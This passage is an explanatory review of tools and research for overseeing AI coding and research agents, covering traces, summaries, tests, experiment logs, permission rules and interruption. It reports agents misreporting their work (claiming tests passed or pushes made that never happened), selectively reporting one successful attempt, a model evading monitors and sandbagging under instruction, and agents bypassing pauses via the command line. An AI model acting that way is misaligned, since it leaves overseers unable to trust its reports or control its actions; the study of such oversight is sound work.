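An engineer can read an agent's plan before the agent has used any computing time, and can object if it proposes to lower the learning rate in one of the two runs. Approving plans therefore gives engineers some control, but a plan is weak evidence of what the agent did afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. Where they could recover a plan, agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of its steps on average. This is not necessarily a fault, since an agent that discovers damaged pages should drop its plan to change the learning rate. Developers were also no more likely to later change an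 agent's code when the agent had departed further from its plan.

A diff is more reliable because the software computes it by comparing files, so the agent can't leave out a line it changed. If the agent lowers the learning rate, the diff shows one line with the old and new values. The engineer can read it in seconds, but she must already know that the other run has to use the same value. The diff also won't show anything the agent did outside the files it covers, such as deleting a batch of web pages from the cluster's storage.

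Long diffs take too long to review. One practitioner now produces 20,000 lines of code in some weeks, which would take a reviewer 50 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) recommends that the agent instead choose what to show based on the task. For a website, the agent would show the finished page. For a data-processing program, it would write a short document on the main steps, such as how the program handles missing values.

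For the conversion code, the most useful display might be a sample of converted pages next to the originals. The engineer would recognise the repeated characters immediately if the sample included a damaged page. But if one page in a hundred is damaged, a random sample of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). A tool that showed the most repetitive pages first would do much better, but someone would have to think of checking for repetition.

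### Full traces and short accounts

The harness records the action trace as the agent works, so the trace doesn't depend on the agent's own description. But the trace is slow to read. The typical session studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich contained 59 actions. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 traces of agents that looked up information on websites and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The others included loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

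Even a patient reader may overlook a missing step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 people used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

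An agent can also miss its instructions without any visible sign. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare versions of its product and loads written instructions as it needs them. A badly formed command causes a visible error, but nothing alerts the user if the agent never loads an instruction.

The usual remedy for a long trace is to have the agent summarize it. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, the typical final report made four claims, and on average a report referred to about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. Any readable summary has to omit most actions, but false claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported pushing code to the shared copy, but the log contained no such push. Kraishan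 and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how often agents make false claims, because the language model they used to judge the claims often disagreed with a human reader. They did find that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of its actions.

An agent's summary is another claim that the engineer has to check. The same model did the work and wrote the summary, and it can describe a step that it planned but never took. The engineer can check the summary against the trace, but only if she can find the relevant part.

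A short account with links to the evidence is meant to solve both problems. Zhang and colleagues' system picks out the web pages an answer depends on and opens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In a trial with 14 people, those who answered correctly took an average of 130 seconds with the system and 168 seconds without it. Accuracy was 82 per cent with the system and 75 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

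Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had another 12 people test a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with each item linked to the trace. People found errors faster with the checklist, but their accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent with it and 73 per cent without. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it if they had used the checklist, perhaps because it showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met. These trials were small and used questions about websites, and they suggest that linked evidence saves time more than it improves judgement.

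The account's content also matters. In an earlier trial, people recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when shown a checklist of requirements. The tasks differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the bad repair would look reasonable too, since the agent read the log, adjusted a setting, restarted the run and confirmed that the loss was falling. A checklist with the item "both runs use the same learning rate", linked to the two settings files, would expose the mistake.

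In these systems, however, a language model usually selects the links, and it can miss some. Zhang and colleagues' system missed 14 per cent of the pages that human annotators considered evidence. The engineer still needs the full trace in case the short account leaves something out.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a lot. In InnovationEval, for example, Fable 5's reasoning showed the purpose of its repeated training runs, which a list of commands could not have done. But the text can omit something that influenced the model's decision or give a reason that played no part in it, and nobody can directly read the calculations that produce each word.

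Users may not see the original reasoning. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained any separate reasoning, and it was typically 40 characters long, which suggests that the tools had shortened it.

Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that monitorability had decreased since the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, in this case from the model's written reasoning. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

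These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, so they don't show that Astra misleads engineers in ordinary work. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That drop is less reassuring if Astra's reasoning has become less informative, although OpenAI's monitors also examine its actions. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. A suspicious remark in the reasoning is worth investigating, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

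### Assuring software that nobody reads

Tests don't depend on the agent's explanations. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But a test can pass because it is incapable of failing, and agents write many of the tests as well as the code. The healthcare manager in Ferris and Bonilla's case study could not read the code, so she had to find other ways to check it. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records. Her process grew by trial and error, and a typical change went through these steps:

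1. The coding agent read a rulebook, the current task lists and instructions for recurring jobs, because it remembered nothing from earlier sessions.
2. The manager described the feature she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's approach.
3. The agent wrote the code and ran the project's tests.
4. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change.
5. The manager tried the feature in a private copy of the system.
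6. If she approved it, the change went live.

She also had new agents run wider audits. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers. When one of these checks confirmed a fault, an agent fixed it, looked for similar faults and, where appropriate, added a test.

She kept control mainly over decisions with lasting or serious consequences. Agents could propose changes and new rules, but she decided which changes went live and which rules to keep. The agents never had access to the practice's live data. She therefore had to understand what each check had shown, but not every decision in the code.

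Trying features in the private copy worked well for visible faults. For hidden ones she relied on tests, but she didn't trust a test just because it passed. She would have a known fault put back to confirm that the right test then failed. An engineer could do the same with the conversion code by restoring the bug and seeing whether any test caught the repeated characters. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with 84 items from public security standards that she had not consulted. The checks covered 69 of them, a respectable share for someone without training. But covering an item doesn't prove that the system is secure, and the models may have learned these standards during their own training.

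The worst failures came from the checks themselves. Besides the faulty backup monitors, one audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If 10 of 100 checks stop running and the other 90 pass, such a report shows 100 per cent. The most disruptive fault was in a monitor that misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it. A similar monitor on a training cluster could keep restarting a healthy four-day run.

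Each of these checks gave reassurance or raised an alarm that its observations didn't justify. A tool could prevent some of this by showing when each check last ran, what it examined and which results are missing, and by asking a person before it acts on an alarm. Adding more reviewing agents is a less certain remedy, because the reviewers here came from the same model family as the coding agent and may have missed the same faults. The study covers one project, managed by the person who designed the process, so it can't establish that the process reduced the number of faults.

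### Experiment records and the 20 attempts

A test can show that a program works, but an engineer needs an experiment to find out whether a new training method is better. Suppose she asks an agent to find a better method, and it reports one that raised the model's score by an amount that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. This means that if the method had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in at most 5 per cent of experiments.

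During the night, however, the agent made 20 independent attempts and reported only the one that succeeded. If none of the methods has any effect, each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

On nearly two nights out of three, the agent would have an apparent improvement to report even though none of its methods worked. To catch this, the engineer needs the records of the agent's other attempts. The diff and the tests wouldn't help her, because the code may be correct and the score genuine.

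| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every run, including failed and cancelled ones | The agent made 20 attempts and reported one |
| Code version and settings of each run | Whether it tried 20 methods or small variations on one |
| Random seeds, the numbers that determine each run's random choices | Whether it repeated a method until it got lucky |
| Data used in each run, with any exclusions | Whether it left out data that spoiled the result |
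| Measure of success, with the time the agent chose it | Whether it chose the measure after seeing the scores |
| All of the scores | Whether the best one stands out from the rest |

The harness or the cluster should log each run when it starts, because an agent that leaves its failures out of its report may also leave them out of its notes. Engineers can also compare the report with the computing bill. If an agent makes twenty half-hour attempts and reports only one, the report accounts for half an hour of computing, but the bill shows ten hours.

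An engineer who knows the number of attempts can correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, a result would need a *p*-value of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 or lower, which keeps the chance of any false success just under 5 per cent. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a similar case. A supervisor tells the agent to report the one significant result out of 12, which has a *p*-value of 0.031, and to suppress the others. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant.

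A stricter threshold also rejects more real improvements, so the engineer might prefer to repeat the winning method with new seeds and data that the agent has not used. If no method works, the first test still produces a false winner 64 per cent of the time. That winner has a 5 per cent chance of passing the second test, so a false winner survives both tests about 3 per cent of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports such a check on three modified coding agents that had come first in early trials. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10 percentage points, and even the largest did not pass the developers' full test.

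Repeating an experiment enough times to trust the result can take a long time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software problems. An agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting an upgrade on one task would take about 21 runs with each of two models. This is practical for experiments that last minutes, but 42 training runs of four days each would occupy a cluster for 168 days. In that case the engineer may have to accept an uncertain result, and the tool should show her how uncertain it is.

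Agents do mistake noise for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyses the logs of agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16 per cent were really better than the best so far, but the agents built later experiments on 91 per cent.

People sometimes encourage an agent to exclude data selectively. At the company that compared versions of its product, a user asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove a particular date, and in some sessions the agent recommended dropping unfavourable days. Engineers could see this in a record of exclusions, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that typical research systems don't record the comparisons an agent discards.

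A finished paper reveals very little about how an AI system chose which results to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied how two research systems, including the second version of The AI Scientist, chose which experiment to pursue or report. The study gave each system five candidates and reversed the order of their test scores, while leaving the scores from earlier stages unchanged. The AI Scientist then picked the candidate with the worst earlier scores 49 per cent of the time, which it had never done before the change. It was choosing by the test scores, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check. An AI auditor that had to detect selective reporting was right 53.5 per cent of the time from the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 70 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. These are older systems, and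 the auditor still made many mistakes even with the logs and code.

An honest analysis can also mislead readers if it is the only one they see. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas, and the agents often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. In 78 per cent of cases, most of the independent experts who reviewed an agent's report found it acceptable. But the reviewers could not tell from one defensible analysis how many others would have reached a different conclusion. Miao and colleagues propose having agents run many plausible analyses and log them all, which takes advantage of how easily agents can repeat an analysis.

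In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the reviewers read the agents' raw output and all of their code and found no concealed or misrepresented experiments. They could establish this only because they had the complete records. One agent had also supplied a single script that reproduced every result in its paper.

### Linking each number to its source

Even with complete records, the engineer has to find the run that produced a particular number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A tool that only searches the files for the number will therefore miss most of these errors. In this sample, such a search accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

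Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the description of the run. It certified 85 claims, about a quarter of the total, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them came from the right source. The annotators found that most of the uncertified claims were traceable too. An engineer can therefore largely trust a link that this checker confirms, but an unconfirmed number isn't necessarily false. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

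A correct link shows the engineer only where a number came from. The two runs with different learning rates would both pass this check, because each score came from the run named in the report.

### Machine-checked proofs

Ferris and Bonilla compare coding agents with early compilers, which translated a programmer's code into machine instructions. As compilers spread after Fortran arrived in the 1950s, checking every instruction by hand became impractical. Computer scientists gradually developed other safeguards, including standard sets of tests, random tests that compare several compilers, and mathematical proofs that a compiler translates correctly.

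For a machine-checked proof, someone writes a specification of exactly what a program must do, and a separate program, the checker, verifies every step of an argument that the code meets it. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones a test's author chose. It also suits work by agents, because the engineer only has to understand the specification and trust the checker, without having to trust or even read the argument.

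The specification is harder to get right for an agent's work than for a compiler's, because a compiler follows exact rules while an agent has to infer what people want from an incomplete request. A proof could show that a faster version of the conversion code gives the same output as the old version for every page. But if the old version turned some pages into strings of one repeated character, the new one would too. A proof also can't establish that the new web pages will improve the model. That requires an experiment.

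## Which features let engineers direct an agent and stop it?

Traces and diffs help an engineer judge an agent's work. To change that work, she needs features that restrain the agent, redirect it or undo its actions. Some rely on software that the agent can't override, while others work only if the model follows an instruction.

| When | Feature | Effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Plan approval | The agent can't start until the engineer accepts its plan | The harness controls the start, but the model has to keep to the plan |
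| Before | Project instructions | The model reads the project's rules in each session | The model |
| Before | Limits on files, networks and spending | Some actions become impossible | The harness, the operating system or the cluster |
| During | Permission prompt | One action waits for an answer | The harness |
| During | Question from the agent | The engineer settles something unclear | The model, which has to notice that it should ask |
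| During | Interruption | The agent stops | The harness |
| During | Redirection | The agent gets a new instruction | The model |
| After | Checkpoint and rollback | Files return to an earlier state | The harness, for the changes it recorded |
| After | Review before merging | Changes stay out of the shared code until someone approves them | The code repository |

Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of project rules, influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what the harness allows. If the engineer with the unstable training run writes "never change the learning rate" in that file, the agent will probably comply, but nothing forces it to. If she makes the settings file read-only instead, the agent can't edit it, but this enforces only part of her rule,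 because the agent might still start a run with a different learning rate typed into the command.

Engineers have reason both to tell an agent the rules and to enforce them with security controls. When Anthropic tested Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, stating the rules reduced the models' attempts to get round them, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Anthropic still advises developers not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control.

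### Plans, instructions and limits

With plan approval, the agent stays in a planning mode until the engineer accepts its plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The lead agent asks a question if a request is unclear, then shows its plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit, replace or accept. If the agent later decides the plan has to change, it returns to planning mode and asks for approval again.

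The steps are ordinary sentences, so people can read and edit them easily, but the model still has to interpret them. One of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI changed a plan mid-task and complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

To measure the value of human help, Mozannar and colleagues gave the agent a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general research and computing skills, the agent completed 30.3 per cent alone and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user. The agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, but this figure understates the help it received, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in the 18 per cent of tasks where the agent gave none. An engineer facing a new fault would also lack the ready-made solutions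 that the simulated user had.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets a researcher and an agent share the work as well as the planning. The tool puts the agent's plan into the researcher's project document, where she can edit the steps, assign each one to herself or the agent, correct a step's output and run later steps again. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and an agent in an ordinary chat window for another. Their median rating for ease of steering, on a five-point scale, was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and none of them rated Cocoa lower. They passively inspected output for 34 per cent of the session with Cocoa, compared with 54 per cent with the chat, and corrected output for longer with Cocoa.

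However, participants did not find Cocoa's results more useful, and the median usefulness rating was 3.5 for both systems. The difference in ease of use could be due to chance. Most of the tasks involved searching and summarising scientific papers, and nobody checked the results independently. The study therefore shows that shared planning can make people more active and give them a sense of control, but not that it leads to better research.

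Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. They kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, experiments and putting new ideas into words, whereas in the lab they had given nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. A 90-minute trial may not show much about how people would divide work with an agent once they know it.

An engineer can limit an agent's access to files and networks without foreseeing its plan. A sandbox can let the agent read the training pages without changing them, and block every outside connection except those on a list. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in isolated containers, and the agent needs the user's approval to visit a website that isn't on the user's list. But permission to connect usually covers the whole destination, as Exame notes. An agent allowed to download a library from a code-sharing site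 may also be able to upload files there, unless another control prevents it.

Usage limits restrict an agent even when each of its actions is harmless. The harness can cap the number of steps and the amount of text the model produces, and the cluster can cap its computing time. Thinking Machines Lab recommends such caps for Inkling 2 Mini, a small model it released in November 2026. According to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*, the company warns that when used as an agent, the model may delete or overwrite files without asking, misreport its actions and get stuck in loops, especially when debugging. The company also advises developers to use a sandbox and require confirmation before potentially irreversible operations.

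### Prompts, questions and interruptions

Once the agent is working, the harness can examine each action before carrying it out. For developers who build agents on Claude Code's software, Anthropic lists these checks in order:

1. If a deny rule matches the action, the harness blocks it, whatever the permission mode.
2. The harness applies the permission mode. One mode approves changes to files, for example, and another approves everything that gets this far.
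3. If an allow rule matches, the harness approves the action.
4. If nothing has settled the matter, the harness calls a function that the developer has written, which can put the question to a person.

The order of the steps can make a badly placed safeguard useless. Suppose the engineer writes an allow rule for the command that starts training jobs, and adds a check on their cost to the function in step 4. Her check will never run, because the allow rule has already approved the command. Anthropic warns that the system skips the check silently.

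A permission prompt usually lets the engineer only approve or refuse, but the engineer may want to tell the agent what to do instead. Four of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to do this. For the unstable run, "inspect the data first" is more useful than "no", because an agent told only "no" may propose another learning rate.

The agent can also ask a question when no rule requires it to. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* uses the term "control points" for moments when an agent could usefully ask because it faces alternatives, a trade-off or a commitment. Current agents support these poorly, according to the paper. One difficulty is that developers have no reliable signal for when an interruption is worthwhile. Mozannar and colleagues settled on telling their agent to ask for help only after the other agents had failed. This saves the user time, but an agent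 that mistakes failure for success will never ask. The agent that lowered the learning rate, for example, saw the loss fall, so it would have had no reason to ask under this instruction.

A harness can force an agent to pause. The system in *PAUSE* (2026) stops a coding agent before its first edit to the source code so that a separate planner can supply a plan. In two of its three harnesses, it does this by blocking the editing tool. But *Before the First Edit* (2026) points out that an agent may be able to make the same change through the command line without triggering the pause.

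Engineers can interrupt an agent even when it hasn't asked them for anything. The harness then stops requesting output from the model and carries out no more of its commands. Jobs the agent has already sent to the cluster may keep running, so a proper stop button also has to find and cancel them. Magentic-UI's users can pause the agent, use its browser themselves and then hand control back.

Redirecting an agent is less certain to work than stopping it. The harness adds the engineer's message to the conversation, but the model only reads it when it next produces text, which may be after a twenty-minute test finishes. The model then has to give the new instruction more weight than its existing plan. If the engineer sees the agent starting a run with the wrong learning rate, she should therefore stop the agent first and explain afterwards.

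### Undoing and reviewing changes

Harnesses save checkpoints of files, so if an agent breaks the conversion code, the engineer can return to the version from before the change. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and continue from there. This would have helped them correct mistakes they had missed while doing something else.

A rollback restores only what the harness recorded. According to Anthropic, Claude Code tracks changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by terminal commands. An engineer could therefore use a rollback to restore a script that the agent edited, but she would need a separate backup to restore a folder of web pages that it deleted with a command. A rollback also can't unsend an email or recover the computing time that the agent used.

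Review before merging protects the code that colleagues share. The agent puts its changes on a branch, a separate line of development, and the repository blocks them from the main version until someone approves them. The repository can enforce this as long as the agent doesn't have the credentials to approve its own work. But the rule covers only the shared code, so an agent can still run an experiment from its own branch, and a colleague may use the result before anyone has reviewed the change.

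### When an agent should ask

Many permission systems sort actions by type, so that reading a file is free, for example, and deleting one requires approval. This is easy to implement, but the same command can be trivial in one place and disastrous in another. A better rule compares the cost of asking with what the answer is likely to save. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the engineer would notice when asked, *L* is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. The table applies the rule to two pairs of identical commands, with invented figures.

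| Action | *p* | *d* | *L* | Average saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary copy of the web pages | 5% | 50% | 30 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Delete the only copy | 5% | 50% | 200 hours | 5 hours |
| Lower the learning rate in a short test | 30% | 50% | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Lower it in the four-day run | 30% | 50% | 96 hours | 14.4 hours |

If an interruption takes six minutes of the engineer's time, the agent should ask about only the second and fourth actions. If every deletion required approval, the agent would interrupt her before deleting the temporary copy. If all changes to settings were allowed, the agent could spoil the experiment.

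Reversibility matters because it reduces *L*. If the agent can quickly restore a file, a mistake does little harm. But a reversible action can still have serious consequences. The engineer can change the learning rate back in a second, but she can't recover the four days. An agent should therefore ask first if an action would be hard to undo, or if other work will depend on the result before anyone is likely to notice a mistake.

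Magentic-UI partly follows this principle. Its developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether actions in between, such as clicking a button, need it. Participants also wanted approval to depend on an action's consequences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting something in a shopping basket.

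The harness can't always predict what an action will do, since a short command may start a program that changes thousands of files. It is often safer to protect an important resource directly than to list the commands that could damage it. If the original pages are in read-only storage, the agent can't overwrite them with an editor, a command or a script.

### A policy for an overnight experiment

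Suppose the engineer leaves an agent to watch her two training runs from ten at night until seven in the morning. It has eight spare processors for tests. Nobody will be awake to answer prompts, so each one could hold up the work for hours. Claude Code has a mode for this situation that never asks and denies any action that would otherwise need an answer, according to Anthropic. A suitable policy might look like this:

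| Permission | Actions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Read the logs, code and training pages; copy saved models; run tests on the spare processors; write to its own folder and branch; pause a main run after saving a copy of the model | Allow rules, with write access only to its own folder and branch |
| Needs approval | Restart a main run; change its code, data or settings; exclude pages from the experiment; use more than the budget | The harness denies the action overnight, and the agent leaves a request for the morning |
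| Blocked | Delete or overwrite the original pages, saved models or logs; change the tests that will compare the models; connect to outside networks; merge code; change its own permissions | Read-only storage, a closed network and no credentials for merging |

The budget is 40 processor-hours, with a limit of one hour per test. A test on all eight processors uses up to eight processor-hours, so the agent can run five full-length tests. The engineer also sets a limit of $50 on the use of the language model. The agent has to stop when any of these conditions is met:

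- It has used up either budget.
- It has run three tests without finding an explanation for a fault.
- New measurements of the loss have stopped arriving.
- The harness has denied three of its actions in a row.
- It is seven o'clock.

When the agent stops, the harness cancels its remaining tests and leaves the main runs as they are. Denied actions are included in the stopping conditions because an agent that meets a barrier may look for a way around it. The harness can count denials, hours and dollars, but only the model can judge whether it has explained a fault. The engineer therefore puts the limit on tests in the written instructions and relies on the budget if the agent ignores that limit.

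At three in the morning, the loss jumps in the run with the new web pages. The agent saves a copy of the model, pauses the run and examines the pages the model trained on just before the jump. It finds the strings of repeated characters, corrects the conversion code on its own branch and runs an hour-long test with cleaned pages. At seven, the engineer finds the paused run, a sample of the damaged pages, the proposed correction and the test result. She approves the correction and restarts the run.

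The pause has delayed training by four hours. If the agent had been free to restart the run and had chosen the wrong repair, she might have had to repeat all 96 hours. Pausing is therefore the better policy if the chance of a wrong repair is more than 4/96, or about 4 per cent. If a very large run used 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each, four idle hours would cost $8,000, and the laboratory would do better to wake an on-call engineer.

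### How Hedwig learns when to check in

A written policy like this requires the engineer to know in advance how much freedom she wants to give the agent. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a coding agent that learns this from her decisions. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all of whom had at least eight years of programming experience and used coding agents every week. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey is small, but it suggests that a single setting wouldn't suit everyone.

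Hedwig runs in the terminal and uses the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sorts a developer's instructions into hard constraints and behavioural guidance. The harness enforces hard constraints, such as never writing to the live system's settings folder. Behavioural guidance covers preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible, and Hedwig adds it to the model's prompt when relevant. Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified each instruction and asks her to confirm.

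Between these limits and preferences, a small statistical model called a classifier decides how much oversight each action needs. It uses 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it involves security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and how confident the language model is. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

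*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Hedwig starts with weights that its creators consider sensible and adjusts them after each decision. In the standard method, the size of an adjustment depends on how wrong the score was. For an action that scored 0.8, the error is 0.2 if the developer approves it and 0.8 if she refuses it, so a refusal moves the weights four times as far. Hedwig stores separate weights for each code repository and never shows them to the language model, so the model can't use them to work out how to avoid a check-in.

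At runtime, the harness checks each proposed action against the hard constraints and then checks its score. In the demonstration by Shukla and colleagues, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead and appear only in the final summary. Actions scoring between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig flags them for later inspection. If an action scores below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer. The language model can also start a check-in itself, and the summary counts these separately. A developer who becomes uneasy about one kind of change can withdraw her trust in that area without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

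These thresholds are permissive. If the score is the chance that the developer would approve an action, one scoring 0.25 goes ahead even though she would probably refuse it. The developer in the demonstration had asked for fewer interruptions, but she might not have expected this. Hedwig can also draw the wrong conclusions from careless approvals. If the tired engineer approves the lower learning rate, Hedwig treats that as evidence that similar changes are safe, although it does record how carefully developers review changes.

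To evaluate Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, and trained the classifier on 20 artificial decisions by each, repeated three times. Hedwig then made 11 changes to a small task-management program to add a summary feature and a filter. Claude Code did the same work with each developer's preferences written in CLAUDE.md. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes needed a check-in.

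| System and developer | Check-ins | Required check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None required | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | None required | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all of the required check-ins (recall 1.00), while Claude Code made half of them (0.50). Four of Hedwig's six check-ins were required (precision 0.67), compared with all of Claude Code's (1.00). Claude Code didn't ask before changing how other code calls two functions, although the instructions in CLAUDE.md required it to. A harness could have enforced that requirement.

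The evaluation is weaker evidence that Hedwig's learning works. The two developers had opposite preferences, but Hedwig checked in only twice more for the cautious one. The comparison also left out Claude Code's permission prompts, which could have stopped every change, and its option to enforce rules with a short program. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition once, with artificial decisions and no real developers, and call the evaluation illustrative.

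The Hedwig paper says that an increase in a learned weight makes automatic approval more likely. If so, the classifier became more willing to approve risky kinds of change for the cautious developer and less willing for the permissive one, which is the wrong way round. Elsewhere the paper interprets an increase in the same weight as a penalty, so the first description may have the sign wrong. The paper also acknowledges that Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible, so it could learn that a developer usually approves deletions without knowing that a particular deletion would remove the only copy.

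### Models that listen while they work

Hedwig decides when to interrupt the engineer. In *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 post, Thinking Machines Lab describes its attempt to make it easier for the engineer to interrupt the AI. With most models, the user and the model take turns. The model receives nothing while the user is typing and takes in nothing new while it answers. The company compares this to settling an important disagreement by email.

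Its model, TML-Interaction-Small, works in "micro-turns", repeatedly processing 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. It can therefore speak while the user is speaking, or react to something it sees without waiting for a question. These short turns leave little time for difficult reasoning, so the interaction model passes such work to a background model along with the whole conversation. While the background model reasons, searches or uses tools, the interaction model keeps talking to the user and brings in the results as they arrive.

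Other voice systems often do something similar with a harness, in which a separate component detects when the user has stopped speaking. Thinking Machines Lab argues that interactivity has to be part of the model itself. A simple speech detector understands much less than the model, so it can't tell whether someone who pauses has finished or is still thinking. It also can't support requests such as "interrupt when I say something wrong". The company expects interactive skills that a model learns in training to improve as models grow.

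The benchmarks mostly measured conversation. In one test, the model needed 0.40 seconds to take its turn, and the fastest competitor needed 0.57. In another, which used recorded situations such as interruptions and background speech, the model scored 77.8 and the next best scored 54.3. Other tests covered following instructions, answering questions about sound and video, and refusing harmful requests. The company also tested whether the model could speak at set times, count repeated exercises in a video or say when an action started and stopped. Competing models with more time to reason did better on some intelligence tests.

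None of the benchmarks tested engineering work, such as writing software or diagnosing a training run, or asked the model to accept a correction during a long task. One did include spoken requests that required tools. The post gives "tell me when I've written a bug in my code" as an example of what a user might say, but reports no test of this. The results also don't show that interactivity has to be part of the model, because the competing systems differ in size, training and much else. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same underlying model, one with built-in interaction and one with a well-designed harness.

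Even so, the approach could help with the redirection problem. An engineer who sees the agent start to change the learning rate could say "leave that alone and look at the data", and the interaction model would receive the correction immediately. Its effect on the work would depend on how quickly the background model responded, which the benchmarks don't measure. A spoken "stop" also relies on a model to follow it, unless the harness acts on it too.

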